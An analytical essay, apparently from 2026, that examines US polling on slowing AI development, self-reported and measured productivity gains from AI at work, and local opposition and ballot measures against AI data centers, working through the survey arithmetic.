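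The public had the same priorities a year earlier. In Just Capital's first survey in the series, published in 2025, both the public and investors were more concerned about accidents, misuse and other consequences of AI than about competition with other countries. They also put AI's effect on social stability ahead of competitiveness. Public concern about safety was therefore not simply a reaction to the incidents of 2026.

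The agreement between investors and the public is more surprising than the ranking itself, since investors might lose money if development slowed. But an accident can also lower a company's share price, and an investor who owns shares in many industries has reason to worry that one AI company could harm their other holdings.

On September 14–15, just after Trump had cited competition with China as a reason not to slow down, Just Capital polled 2,000 adults and reported that the public wanted the United States and China to work together on AI safety. Cooperation would avoid the choice that divided respondents in the Politico poll, because neither country would have to fall behind if both slowed down. In the August survey, however, 35% of adults said that the difficulty of getting AI companies in other countries to cooperate would be a major problem during a pause, and 40% said the same about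 the United States losing its technological or military dominance.

### Why people who like AI would slow it down

Frequent users probably gain the most from AI, yet they were the most willing to slow its development. These positions are compatible, because a slowdown wouldn't take away the AI they already use.

Suppose a woman gets a benefit worth *B* a year from her current AI tools and expects the next generation of models to add another *G* a year. A pause lasting *T* years costs her the improvements she would have had:

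cost of the pause = G × T

She keeps *B* because her current tools go on working. Now suppose that the pause lowers the probability of some disaster by *r*, and that the disaster would cost her *L*. She gains if

r × L > G × T

If the next models would add $500 a year, a one-year pause costs her $500. If the pause makes her one percentage point less likely to lose $100,000, for example through several years without work, that reduction in risk is worth $1,000. She should support the pause however much she likes her current tools. The figures are invented, but *B* would not affect the comparison with any other numbers either. The Monitor's main question roughly measures *B*.

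People who benefit a great deal from AI may also have more to lose from a serious accident, because governments could respond by banning tools they depend on. That would add part of *B* to the possible loss. But frequent users may also expect more from new models, so they would lose more from a pause. The calculation explains how someone can like AI and want it slowed down, but not why daily users would want this more than others.

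Experience with AI's mistakes might explain that. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has probably caught it inventing facts, and a pause to evaluate new models could give her a better product. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, has a different reason. She regularly uses AI to create assignments and help with tests, but she worries about what it does to children and wants the government to regulate AI companies. Her concern has little to do with the benefit she gets from AI at work.

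Daily AI users weren't especially hostile to AI companies. When Just Capital asked who should monitor AI safety, 29% of daily users chose an industry coalition, compared with 18% of all adults. This is consistent with daily users liking AI and wanting it tested better, while being fairly comfortable with AI companies doing the testing.

The Monitor and the pause survey together also show that many people must hold both views. In August, 56% reported a positive overall effect from AI, and 72% supported a pause a day after the Monitor's fieldwork ended. If both samples represent the same public, the two groups must overlap by at least

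56% + 72% − 100% = 28%

At least half of the people with good experiences therefore supported a pause or slowdown. If the 56% excludes people who weren't sure, and they made up a tenth of adults, the minimum overlap falls to about 22% of adults, or more than two in five of those with good experiences. CBS used stricter wording and found that 55% wanted companies to slow down or stop, which would put the minimum at 11% of adults before any adjustment for unsure people. The true overlap is probably well above these minimums, which assume that as few people with good experiences as possible supported a slowdown.

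### Reasons to doubt the frequent users' answers

Daily AI users were more likely than other people to support a pause, and also more likely to call each of five possible downsides a major problem. Among daily users, 40% said this of an economic downturn and 36% of lost jobs at AI and construction companies, compared with 26% and 30% of all adults. Daily users may have thought harder about the subject and see both sides of it. They may also be more inclined to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, or to choose strong answers.

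Just Capital could test for agreeableness by asking half of its respondents whether they support a pause and the other half whether they support continuing at the current speed. If daily users were more likely than others to say yes to each question, agreeableness would explain at least part of their support.

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 21% of adults used AI every day for personal activities in November 2025. If the share was the same in Just Capital's sample, the 78% support among daily users comes from about 210 people, and support among the other 790 was about 70%. Even if Just Capital had drawn its sample at random, the margin of error on that gap would be about ±6 points before weighting, so the gap is barely distinguishable from chance. The gap in strong support is much clearer, at 49% among daily users and about 33% among everyone else.

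A few dozen careless or fraudulent respondents could still have produced both gaps. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 respondents were bogus, a share within the range Pew found for opt-in and crowdsourced polls, and all of them claimed to use AI every day and strongly supported a pause. Without them, about 71% of the remaining 160 daily users would support a pause and 33% would support it strongly, almost the same as among everyone else.

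That is close to a worst case. If the same 50 people had also called every downside a major problem, only about 16% of the genuine daily users would have said this about job losses, compared with 28% of everyone else. That gap would be odd, so there were probably fewer than 50 such respondents. It seems safest to conclude that daily users are at least about as willing as others to slow AI down, and to treat the claim that they are the most willing as unproven.

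AP-NORC's poll of a random sample makes the pattern harder to dismiss entirely. It found that people under 30 were more worried about the speed of AI development than people aged 60 and over. Young adults use chatbots more, so this fits the idea that familiarity and caution can go together. But the age groups also differ in other ways, including the need to find a first job.

Just Capital's phrase "pausing or slowing" also combines two policies, and CBS found that far more people want to slow AI development than to stop it. The stated purpose, more careful evaluation, is hard to object to. A daily user who imagines a two-week delay for extra testing and one who wants to halt AI research for ten years would both count as supporters. Present benefits combined with fear of the future better explain the second user's answer, since the first may only want fewer mistakes in next month's model.

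### Whether the safety news reached the Monitor

The Monitor's overall score didn't fall after Amodei's call for a slower pace or after Anthropic's October disclosure. One explanation is that people judge AI's effect on their lives by their own experience, which a breach at a company they have never heard of doesn't change.

However, the Monitor could easily have missed a small fall. The difference between two editions has a margin of about ±8 points, so the 2-point rise from August to September could reflect anything from a 6-point fall to a 10-point rise. The August to October result is more informative because a 7-point rise with the same margin leaves room for a fall of only about 1 point. Any lasting damage to the overall score must therefore have been very small, or something else must have offset it. Rising share prices may have done so, since the investment score rose by 10 points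 over the same period.

Some of the incidents had already happened by August, so it was not a clean baseline either. That month, Just Capital's newsletter mentioned an Axios report that OpenAI was delaying its Astra model for more safety testing. People who would change their opinion of AI because of such news may already have done so.

Opinions that ought to be more sensitive to safety news hardly moved either. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 71% of respondents said this to The Economist and YouGov in May, the same share as in October, although the October figure covers only registered voters. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63%, close to AP-NORC's 64% in September. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did, so the two polls aren't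 strictly comparable. Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and late September, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55% to 53%.

News of the AI incidents in autumn 2026 seems to have had little effect on either people's opinions about AI's dangers or their accounts of their own experiences with it. This weakens the idea that personal experience is especially resistant to news. Evidence for that idea would be a change in people's opinions about the dangers without a change in their accounts of their own lives. Perhaps most people already thought AI was moving too fast and the incidents only confirmed that view, or perhaps few people followed the incidents closely.

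Safety news should affect answers to the Monitor's question about the next few years more than answers about effects so far. But the score for the next few years moved by no more than 3 points between editions, which is too little to interpret. Just Capital could learn more by asking whether respondents had heard about a particular incident, but people who follow AI news differ from others in many ways. Harris could avoid that problem by showing a randomly chosen half of the respondents a short account of an incident before they rate AI's effect on them, then comparing the two halves' net scores. With about 500 people in each half, a difference of less than about 11 points could be due to chance, so detecting a smaller effect would take several editions.

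## Whether AI makes people more productive at work

Researchers can check people's accounts of their own work more easily than their opinions about AI's dangers, because an hour saved should have a visible effect, perhaps an extra report or a shorter day. Checking matters here because work had the highest score in the Monitor's September edition, at +44.

Productivity means output per hour of work. Harris asked a broader question, since AI can also affect people at work by sparing them dull tasks or making them worry about layoffs. Surveys of workers cover many occupations, but they rely on people guessing how long their work would have taken without AI. Experiments measure that time, but usually in a single occupation. Government records of output, hours and pay cover nearly everyone, but many things besides AI affect those figures.

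### What workers report

*Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, surveyed a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 heads of household in December 2024 and again in December 2025. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they had felt more productive at work since the introduction of AI. Among workers with some exposure to AI, 6% agreed strongly, 47% disagreed strongly and 21% chose the middle. The remaining 26% or so agreed or disagreed mildly, so at most 32% felt more productive.

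The Monitor's results are much more favorable. In August 2026, 57% of those who rated AI's effect on them at work called it positive. Better models and wider use over those eight months may explain some of the difference, as may the Monitor's panel, if it attracts people who like technology. People can also like what AI does for them at work without feeling more productive. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because someone who strongly disagrees that AI has made her more productive may simply have noticed no change. Bracha and colleagues think many of these workers have jobs that are hard to combine with AI, since the workers hadn't handed any tasks over to it.

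Scientists report large gains. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They reported an average saving of nearly seven hours a week, which the scientists mostly put back into research. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) adds an important detail: the average covers only researchers who reported a net saving. If eight in ten did and the rest broke even, the average for everyone would be about five and a half hours. (The eight in ten is an invented figure.)

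Checking AI's output takes up some of the time AI saves. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Hall noted that the scientists came from online panels, which may contain too many frequent AI users. Google, which led the study, also sells AI.

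Even if the scientists really do save seven hours, they may not complete seven more hours' worth of research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. A chemist who now has ten good ideas a month instead of five, but can still test only two, has saved time without getting more results.

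Many other workers say AI has given them more to do. The 34% in Just Capital's *34% of Workers Say AI Has Increased Their Workload* includes 10% who say their workload has increased significantly since their company began using AI. A heavier workload can come with higher or lower productivity. A claims handler who closes 12 cases a day instead of 10 in the same hours is 20% more productive, but one who still closes 10 and spends an extra hour correcting AI drafts is less productive.

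The poll doesn't distinguish between these cases, although respondents mostly blamed checking, which sounds more like the second. Just Capital suggested that companies may be in an early period when teaching AI takes more labor than it saves. That is possible, but the poll can't establish it because it covered workload and didn't measure how much labor AI saved. Just Capital also didn't give the poll's sample size or the wording of its questions.

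Whether heavy use of AI wears people down seems to depend partly on the employer. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 US employees from 2023 to early 2026. Among employees who saw no clear AI strategy at their organization, frequent AI use was associated with burnout 0.115 standard deviations higher, a small difference. Among those who saw a clear strategy, the difference was about 0.04. The contrast was sharper among people who had changed employers, for whom the difference was 0.27 without a clear strategy and about 0.04 with one. Frequent users who trusted their leaders also reported larger productivity gains, but these gains are self-reported, and people who trust their leaders may also think better of the software those leaders chose.

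People may also save time on things that matter little. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). Their median estimates were that AI made their tasks three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question about value. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs.

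METR doubted even the lower figures. Excluding its own staff and their contacts, only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. It looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's employees, who know its research on how badly people judge such gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

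Looking back a year, the median respondent thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR was running an experiment on AI and software developers that month, and its results were quite different.

### Experiments with random assignment

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is a poor way to measure AI's effect on productivity. Users tend to be better educated and better paid, and they may have been more productive to begin with. In a randomized experiment, chance decides who gets AI, or for which tasks, so the two groups should be alike on average, even in traits nobody measured. AI is therefore the likely cause of any difference too large to be luck.

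METR ran its trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced contributors to large open-source software projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, most of them small enough to finish in an hour or two, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Because each developer did some tasks with AI and some without, differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

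The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, but believed it had reduced their time by about 20%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. It is much more certain that the developers misjudged AI's effect, because even if the true slowdown was only 2%, they were off by more than 20 percentage points. Reading and correcting a draft may take less effort than writing code from scratch, and people could easily mistake less effort for less time.

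The trial now provides little evidence of how useful AI is for programmers, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| METR trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
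| From August 2025, original developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means developers finished sooner with AI. Both later intervals include zero, so the measurements alone don't prove a speedup. METR (2026) nevertheless thinks the true speedup was probably larger than these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

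Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand and one that takes 20. AI shortens each of the nine by 5% and cuts the long one to two hours, so the total falls from 38 hours to about 19. If the developer keeps the long task out of METR's study, METR would measure a saving of only 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some developers. Those who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) concluded that recent models speed developers up materially. That seems likely, but the conclusion relies partly on developers' own accounts, and the first trial gives good reason to be careful with those.

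One way around the refusals is to give everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures only the difference between the two models. If Opus 4.6 also helped, the gain from Fable 5 over working by hand would be larger.

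In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), one of the best-known studies of AI at work, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond looked at a company that gave its customer support agents an AI assistant, which suggested replies during chats with customers. The company introduced it to different agents at different times, so the economists could compare agents who already had it with those still waiting. The study was not a randomized experiment, but it used company records instead of the agents' impressions. Agents with the assistant resolved more problems per hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most experienced gained little.

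Less experienced people don't always benefit, however. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had participants comparable to early-career workers teach themselves a technical subject, and randomly gave some a language model. Those with the model did better on average. Participants who were good at questioning it and checking its answers gained a lot, while those who were bad at this gained little or did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would benefit. A support agent who is given ready-made suggestions may need less of this skill than someone who has to write their own prompts.

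Experiments in ordinary workplaces are still fairly rare. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines 14 studies of programmers, of which seven took place in laboratories and only three in companies. There is now good evidence that AI makes people more productive in some jobs, but nobody has run a trial across the range of jobs that the Monitor's respondents have.

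### What happens to four saved hours

Suppose an office worker spends six hours of her 40-hour week writing routine documents, and AI cuts that to two. She is likely to remember that she now writes those documents three times as fast, but she has saved four hours, or 10% of her week.

Her output then depends on what she does with those hours. If *c* of them go on checking AI's work and *r* on rest, and each remaining hour produces *v* units, her weekly output is

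40 + v × (4 − c − r)

| What happens to the four hours | Weekly output | Recorded hours | Change in output per recorded hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does more of her usual work | 44 | 40 | +10% |
| Half go on checking, half on her usual work | 42 | 40 | +5% |
| She does tasks worth half as much | 42 | 40 | +5% |
| She takes it easier during the workday | 40 | 40 | 0% |
| She goes home early | 40 | 36 | +11% |

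She would probably tell the Monitor that AI had a positive effect on her at work in all of these cases, but her employer gets more work out of her in only three. Her productivity rises most when she goes home early, although she produces nothing extra. Resting at her desk makes her week more pleasant but doesn't change any statistic.

If checking takes more than four hours, she is slower than before. She may not notice, because drafting still feels effortless and she does the checking in short stretches over the week.

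### Output, hours and pay

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure from the same agency. The 3.6% is an annualized rate, which is how much productivity would grow in a year at that quarter's pace. Productivity actually rose about 0.9% during the quarter. Since it grew 2.1% over the full year, it must have grown at an annualized rate of only about 1.6% over the previous three quarters.

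Swings of that size would easily hide the gains AI has probably brought so far. Makridis found that the share of employees who use AI frequently rose from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026, an increase of at least 17 percentage points. If each new frequent user became 10% more productive, as in the first row of the table, workforce productivity would rise by about 1.7% over roughly three years, or a little under 0.6% a year. If they spent half the saved time on checking, the gain would be about 0.3% a year. The true effect could be larger because well-paid people, who account for more of the economy's output, use AI more. About 46% of those earning at least $180,000 were frequent users, compared with about 19% of those earning under $48,000.

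Gains of 0.3% or 0.6% a year would add up over a decade, but nobody could isolate them in a single year's productivity growth of 2.1%. Productivity also rises when companies buy better machines or lay off their least productive workers. The national figures therefore neither confirm nor refute what the Monitor's respondents reported about their own jobs.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard ran a sharper test by linking individual Danish workers' survey answers about chatbot use to government records of their pay and hours. They found no substantial effect on either. Bracha and colleagues cite the same research as finding that workers spend less time on some tasks and move on to new ones. The two findings are compatible, since someone who fills the saved hours with new assignments works as long as before and usually earns the same. However,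 the Danish records come from the first years of chatbots and may be a poor guide to the effects of AI agents that can work alone for hours.

Employers also take time to reorganize. If one department writes proposals twice as fast but the legal team still takes a week to approve each one, customers won't get them much sooner. A company first spends money and time on training and new procedures, with little benefit until later. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve. Most companies still seem to be near the start of it. Only 26% of the employees in Makridis's study strongly agreed that their employer had communicated a clear plan for AI, up from 15% in 2024.

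Gains may be much larger in a company whose staff use AI for almost everything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers one such company, which also builds the AI. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The uncertainty is large, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An insurance office or a school can't expect the same results, because most of its work is less like programming.

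When productivity does rise, the gains can go to employers instead of workers, raising output per hour but not pay. Unit labor costs, the wages and benefits businesses pay per unit of output, fell at an annualized rate of 0.7% in the third quarter, while output per hour rose 3.6%. Hourly pay and benefits therefore grew at a rate of about 2.9% before inflation, more slowly than output per hour. One quarter is weak evidence, and Newsroom America noted that the release gave no reasons for the changes. But few workers seem to be asking for a share of the gains from AI. Even among the 6% in the Boston Fed study who felt most strongly that AI had made them more productive, an estimated 14% were more likely to ask for a raise because of it.

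### What a score of +44 can mean

An older survey shows that a score like the Monitor's can be positive even when few people feel more productive. Brookings surveyed a probability panel of 1,163 adults in June 2025. Only 19% said AI had increased their productivity in daily tasks, including 4% who reported a significant increase. Another 22% reported no change, and 53% weren't sure or said the question didn't apply to them. The remaining 6% presumably reported a loss or skipped the question.

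Just Capital would leave out the 53%. If the remaining 6% all reported lower productivity, the net score would be +28 (13 ÷ 47). If they all skipped the question, it would be +46 (19 ÷ 41). A survey in which fewer than one adult in five felt more productive could therefore have produced a score as high as the Monitor's +44. More people use AI at work now, so the share who feel more productive is probably higher, but the score alone doesn't show by how much.

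The score also doesn't measure how much anyone gained, or whether the gain was real. The developers in METR's first trial were slower with AI but believed they were faster, so they would presumably have given positive answers too.

How wrong would workers have to be for the good news to disappear? Take the August split of 57% positive and 9% negative, and suppose that a share *x* of the positive group had in fact become less productive, while everyone else had judged correctly. Gains and losses would balance when

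57 × (1 − x) = 9 + 57 × x

which gives x = 48/114, or about 42%. Errors on that scale are possible, as the 2025 trial showed, but they are unlikely now that the tools are better and studies based on companies' own records have found real gains. It is reasonable to read the +44 as evidence that more workers are helped by AI than hindered by it. It would be a mistake to read it as a measure of how much more Americans produce.

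The score may also reflect a benefit that productivity studies miss. Developers turned down $50 an hour for work of their own choosing because they would have had to do half of it without AI. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. People often exaggerate what they would sacrifice, but these respondents evidently value AI at work, perhaps partly because it relieves them of tedious tasks. That is a good reason to answer "positive" to the Monitor's question.

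### Liking AI and fearing for the job

While AI tools were improving, the share of workers who worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% a year later, according to Bracha and colleagues. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since each survey had 800 workers and the margin of error on the change would be under 3 points. No respondents with a doctorate were worried in 2024, but 14% were in 2025.

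The study estimated how the worry varied with how productive people felt AI made them, after accounting for income, age, education, industry and other traits. The worry was not simply highest among people who got nothing out of AI.

| "I feel more productive" since AI | Share of workers exposed to AI | Fear losing their job to AI | Face new, unmanageable expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 47% | 6.4% | 2% |
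| Neutral | 21% | 21.2% | 19% |
| Strongly agree | 6% | 6.1% | 9% |

Workers with the largest productivity gains and workers with none were about equally unworried, probably for different reasons. A plumber may feel safe because AI can't do much of his job, while an analyst may feel safe because AI makes her more valuable. People in the middle had often handed some of their tasks to AI without becoming noticeably more productive, so they may have good reason to worry about how much their employer still needs them.

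The group with the largest gains is small. Even if all 1,300 or so respondents had been workers exposed to AI, 6% would be about 78 people, and the margin of error on the group's 6.1% figure would be at least ±5 points. The group's difference from the neutral group is too large for that margin to explain. The direction of causation is less clear, because people who already feel secure may be more willing to experiment with AI and so get more out of it.

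About 10% of workers feared for their own job, while 60% thought AI would bring layoffs or fewer workers in their industry. The gap was wider in trade, manufacturing and transportation, where 3% feared for their own job and 65% expected layoffs or fewer workers. Many workers also expected AI to create new positions, including more than half of those in business and leisure services, where fear of losing one's job was among the highest.

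AI can make every worker on a team more productive and still lead to a lost job. For example, on a team of 20 people who each produce 40 units a week, AI might save each person four hours, half of which go on checking, so each now produces 42 units. Nineteen people can then produce 798 units, almost as many as the 800 that all 20 produced before. The employer can keep everyone if customers want 5% more of what the team makes. Otherwise, it can do without one person, even though all 20 could truthfully have reported in the Monitor that AI was good for them at work.

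A worker who understands this has reason to be less optimistic about the next few years, but not to change her answer about AI's effect so far. Refusing to use AI wouldn't protect her job, because the hours her colleagues save would still put it at risk.

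## Votes and polls on data centers

Residents of a town can sometimes keep out the data centers that run AI, while an office worker can do little about AI in the job market. A data center is a warehouse full of computers. Those built for AI need a lot of electricity, a large plot of land and often water for cooling. Whittaker named data centers among the causes of the Monitor's negative score for the environment.

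### What people can see for themselves

In August, 40% reported a negative effect on the environment and 23% reported a positive one, but few of them can have observed it themselves. People who live near a data center can see its construction, hear it hum and attend council meetings about its water supply. Power bills don't show how much of an increase comes from data centers and how much from fuel prices, storm repairs or new power lines. Nearly everyone depends on the news for information about effects on rivers or carbon emissions.

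Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) described a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners in which only 8% of opponents lived near a data center. Desjardins, in *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, reported neighbors' complaints about noise and falling property values, and Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor, told Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, that many Americans now judge data centers from the experience of living near one. But if about 65% of adults are opposed, opponents who live near a data center make up only roughly 5% of adults. Even if all of them had given the environment a negative rating in August, they would account for only about an eighth of the 40% who did.

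Living near a data center may not change many people's minds. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) cited an April Pew poll in which people near an existing or planned data center had much the same views as everyone else.

### Why the polls disagree

Gallup asked in March whether people would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported that 71% were opposed (48% strongly) and 27% were in favor. In a newsletter that summer, Just Capital reported a much closer result from its own polling, with 47% opposed, 39% in favor and 13% undecided. For a data center ten miles away, 49% were opposed and 37% in favor. The newsletter didn't give the wording of either question.

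Most other polls are closer to Gallup's. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked more than 3,200 adults almost the same question and found 65% opposed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports 61% opposed, even though people could choose "neither". Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quoted an October CNBC poll in which 63% didn't want a data center nearby. The main exception is a Harvard/MIT poll, reported in Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026), in which supporters outnumbered opponents.

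| Poll | Date (2026) | Location of the data center | In favor | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones (Gallup) | March | "In your area" | 27% | 71% |
| Axios (Harvard/MIT) | Published in April | In respondents' areas | 40% | 32% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | In respondents' area | 14% | 61% |
| Just Capital | Summer | Not stated | 39% | 47% |
| Just Capital | Summer | Ten miles away | 37% | 49% |
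| Political Wire (CNBC) | October | Nearby | 13% | 63% |

Undecided people explain some of the gap between Gallup and Just Capital. Among those who took a side, 72% were opposed in Gallup's poll and 55% in Just Capital's, which narrows the gap from 24 points to about 18. Just Capital's poll came later and opposition was growing, which makes the gap harder to explain. Opposition rose 12 points between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys.

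Just Capital's first question may have been about data centers in general, which would probably draw much less opposition than a question about data centers in respondents' own towns. In a Stockton University poll described by Lundry (2026) in *Data Center Doldrums*, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town.

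A general question could explain the 47%, but not the 49% for a site ten miles away, because CNBC also asked about a ten-mile distance and found far less support. The remaining difference probably comes from the sample or the unpublished wording. Small additions to a question can have large effects. In a poll by the advocacy group Climate Power (2026), opponents of data centers powered by fossil fuels led by 16 points, while supporters of data centers powered by clean energy led by 25.

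Whittaker concluded from the ten-mile result that "not in my backyard" concerns were not the main motive. But ten miles is close enough that the site may well use the same electricity supplier, so someone worried about bills has no reason to mind it less than a nearer one. The Stockton poll is a better test because it compared a respondent's own town with the whole country, and distance mattered a lot in its results.

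Another Just Capital result makes the 47% look low. When asked about the pace of AI, 16% of respondents wanted development stopped and 43% wanted it slowed so that it used only existing data centers. So 59% preferred an option that would need no new AI data centers, 12 points more than the 47% who said they opposed them.

### Reasons, and minds that might change

In Just Capital's poll, 34% of opponents cited rising electricity and utility bills and 22% cited the environment. Bills were also the top concern in a national TrueDot.ai survey that OpenAI paid for. Lundry reported that 23% of voters in that survey worried most about higher electricity bills, 15% about harms from AI, 15% about strain on the power grid and 13% about water use.

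The order of concerns changes when people answer in their own words. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), researchers at the University of Massachusetts reported an August survey in which 65% opposed local data centers. Asked to explain, 28% mentioned environmental damage and 15% mentioned their quality of life. One person in the second group listed noise, energy and the look of the buildings, so the categories overlap. The Harvard researcher who oversaw the poll with the favorable result also thought electricity prices mattered less than how a huge project might change a community.

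Some of the opposition to data centers may be opposition to AI itself. Seb Wride of the polling firm Public First made that argument in Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026), where he described developers as caught up in "an otherwise intangible argument about how fast to move on AI". In Annenberg's results, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points while people's expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed, so a general dislike of AI could explain why opposition is high but not why it rose so quickly.

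Just Capital also found that 51% of opponents could still change their minds, most likely if they shared directly in the profits. By this measure only about 23% of all adults were firm opponents, half the share who told Gallup they were strongly opposed. That may understate firm opposition, because few people like to describe themselves as closed to argument. Developers have begun to test whether payments change minds. The same newsletter series pointed to a *Wall Street Journal* story about companies offering cash to residents of a small Pennsylvania town.

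### The November ballot measures

Whittaker wrote after the midterm elections that there had been 41 local measures on data centers in ten states, and that all but one of the reported results had gone against development. Bonatesta (2026) confirms this in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election reference site Ballotpedia. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have allowed or supported them. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published the day after the vote, counted two exceptions.

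Lundry, who built a results tracker, counted 47 measures, 46 of which went against data centers. Much of the difference between his count and Bonatesta's is in Maine, where Lundry lists seven moratoriums and Bonatesta lists three. Both lists show the same measure as the only one that did not go against data centers.

In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres in February so that a developer could build data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot, and about 80% of voters chose to overturn each one. The developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer, so the project was probably already over when many people turned out to vote against it.

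In Grove City, Ohio, 55% of voters backed a measure that requires developers to get voters' approval for any project that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts or uses over 500,000 gallons of water a day.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The ballot text didn't mention data centers. Some of these voters may have welcomed a data center, but others may have opposed extra requirements for industrial projects in general.

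Lundry found a similar pattern across the country.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote against data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to allow them | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Complete bans | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size | 14 | 71% |
| Rules on procedure | 5 | 51% |

(The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, requires developers of very large data centers who seek certain tax breaks to provide a financial guarantee. It passed with 87%.)

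### What a vote adds to a survey

Survey respondents can oppose a data center without consequences, but a town that blocks one may lose tax revenue and construction work, the benefits that supporters stressed in a Fortune (2025) report on the previous year's elections. In Lundry's table, binding measures did somewhat worse than advisory ones, but bans and votes on specific projects still won more than 70% on average. The gap should have been much larger if people opposed data centers only when doing so had no consequences. The comparison is rough because different towns held different kinds of votes.

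The margins are more informative than the number of wins, because data centers would lose every vote even if only 65% of people in each town opposed them. Across all 47 measures, 73% of roughly 260,000 votes went against data centers. That is almost the same as the 72% in Gallup's poll, excluding people without an opinion, and far above Just Capital's 55%.

The towns that voted were not typical, however. Many held a vote because residents had organized against a project, and a town that welcomes data centers has little reason to hold one. To use invented figures, suppose opposition ranged evenly from 45% to 85% across towns, with an average of 65%, and only towns above 60% held a vote. Data centers would lose every vote, with an average of 72.5% against them, even though one town in eight would have approved them. The November results are therefore compatible with opposition well below 73%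 nationwide.

The number of voters was also small. More than 100 million Americans voted in each of the 2018 and 2022 midterms, so 260,000 votes would be about a quarter of one percent of a similar turnout. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted that most ballots had no measure on data centers.

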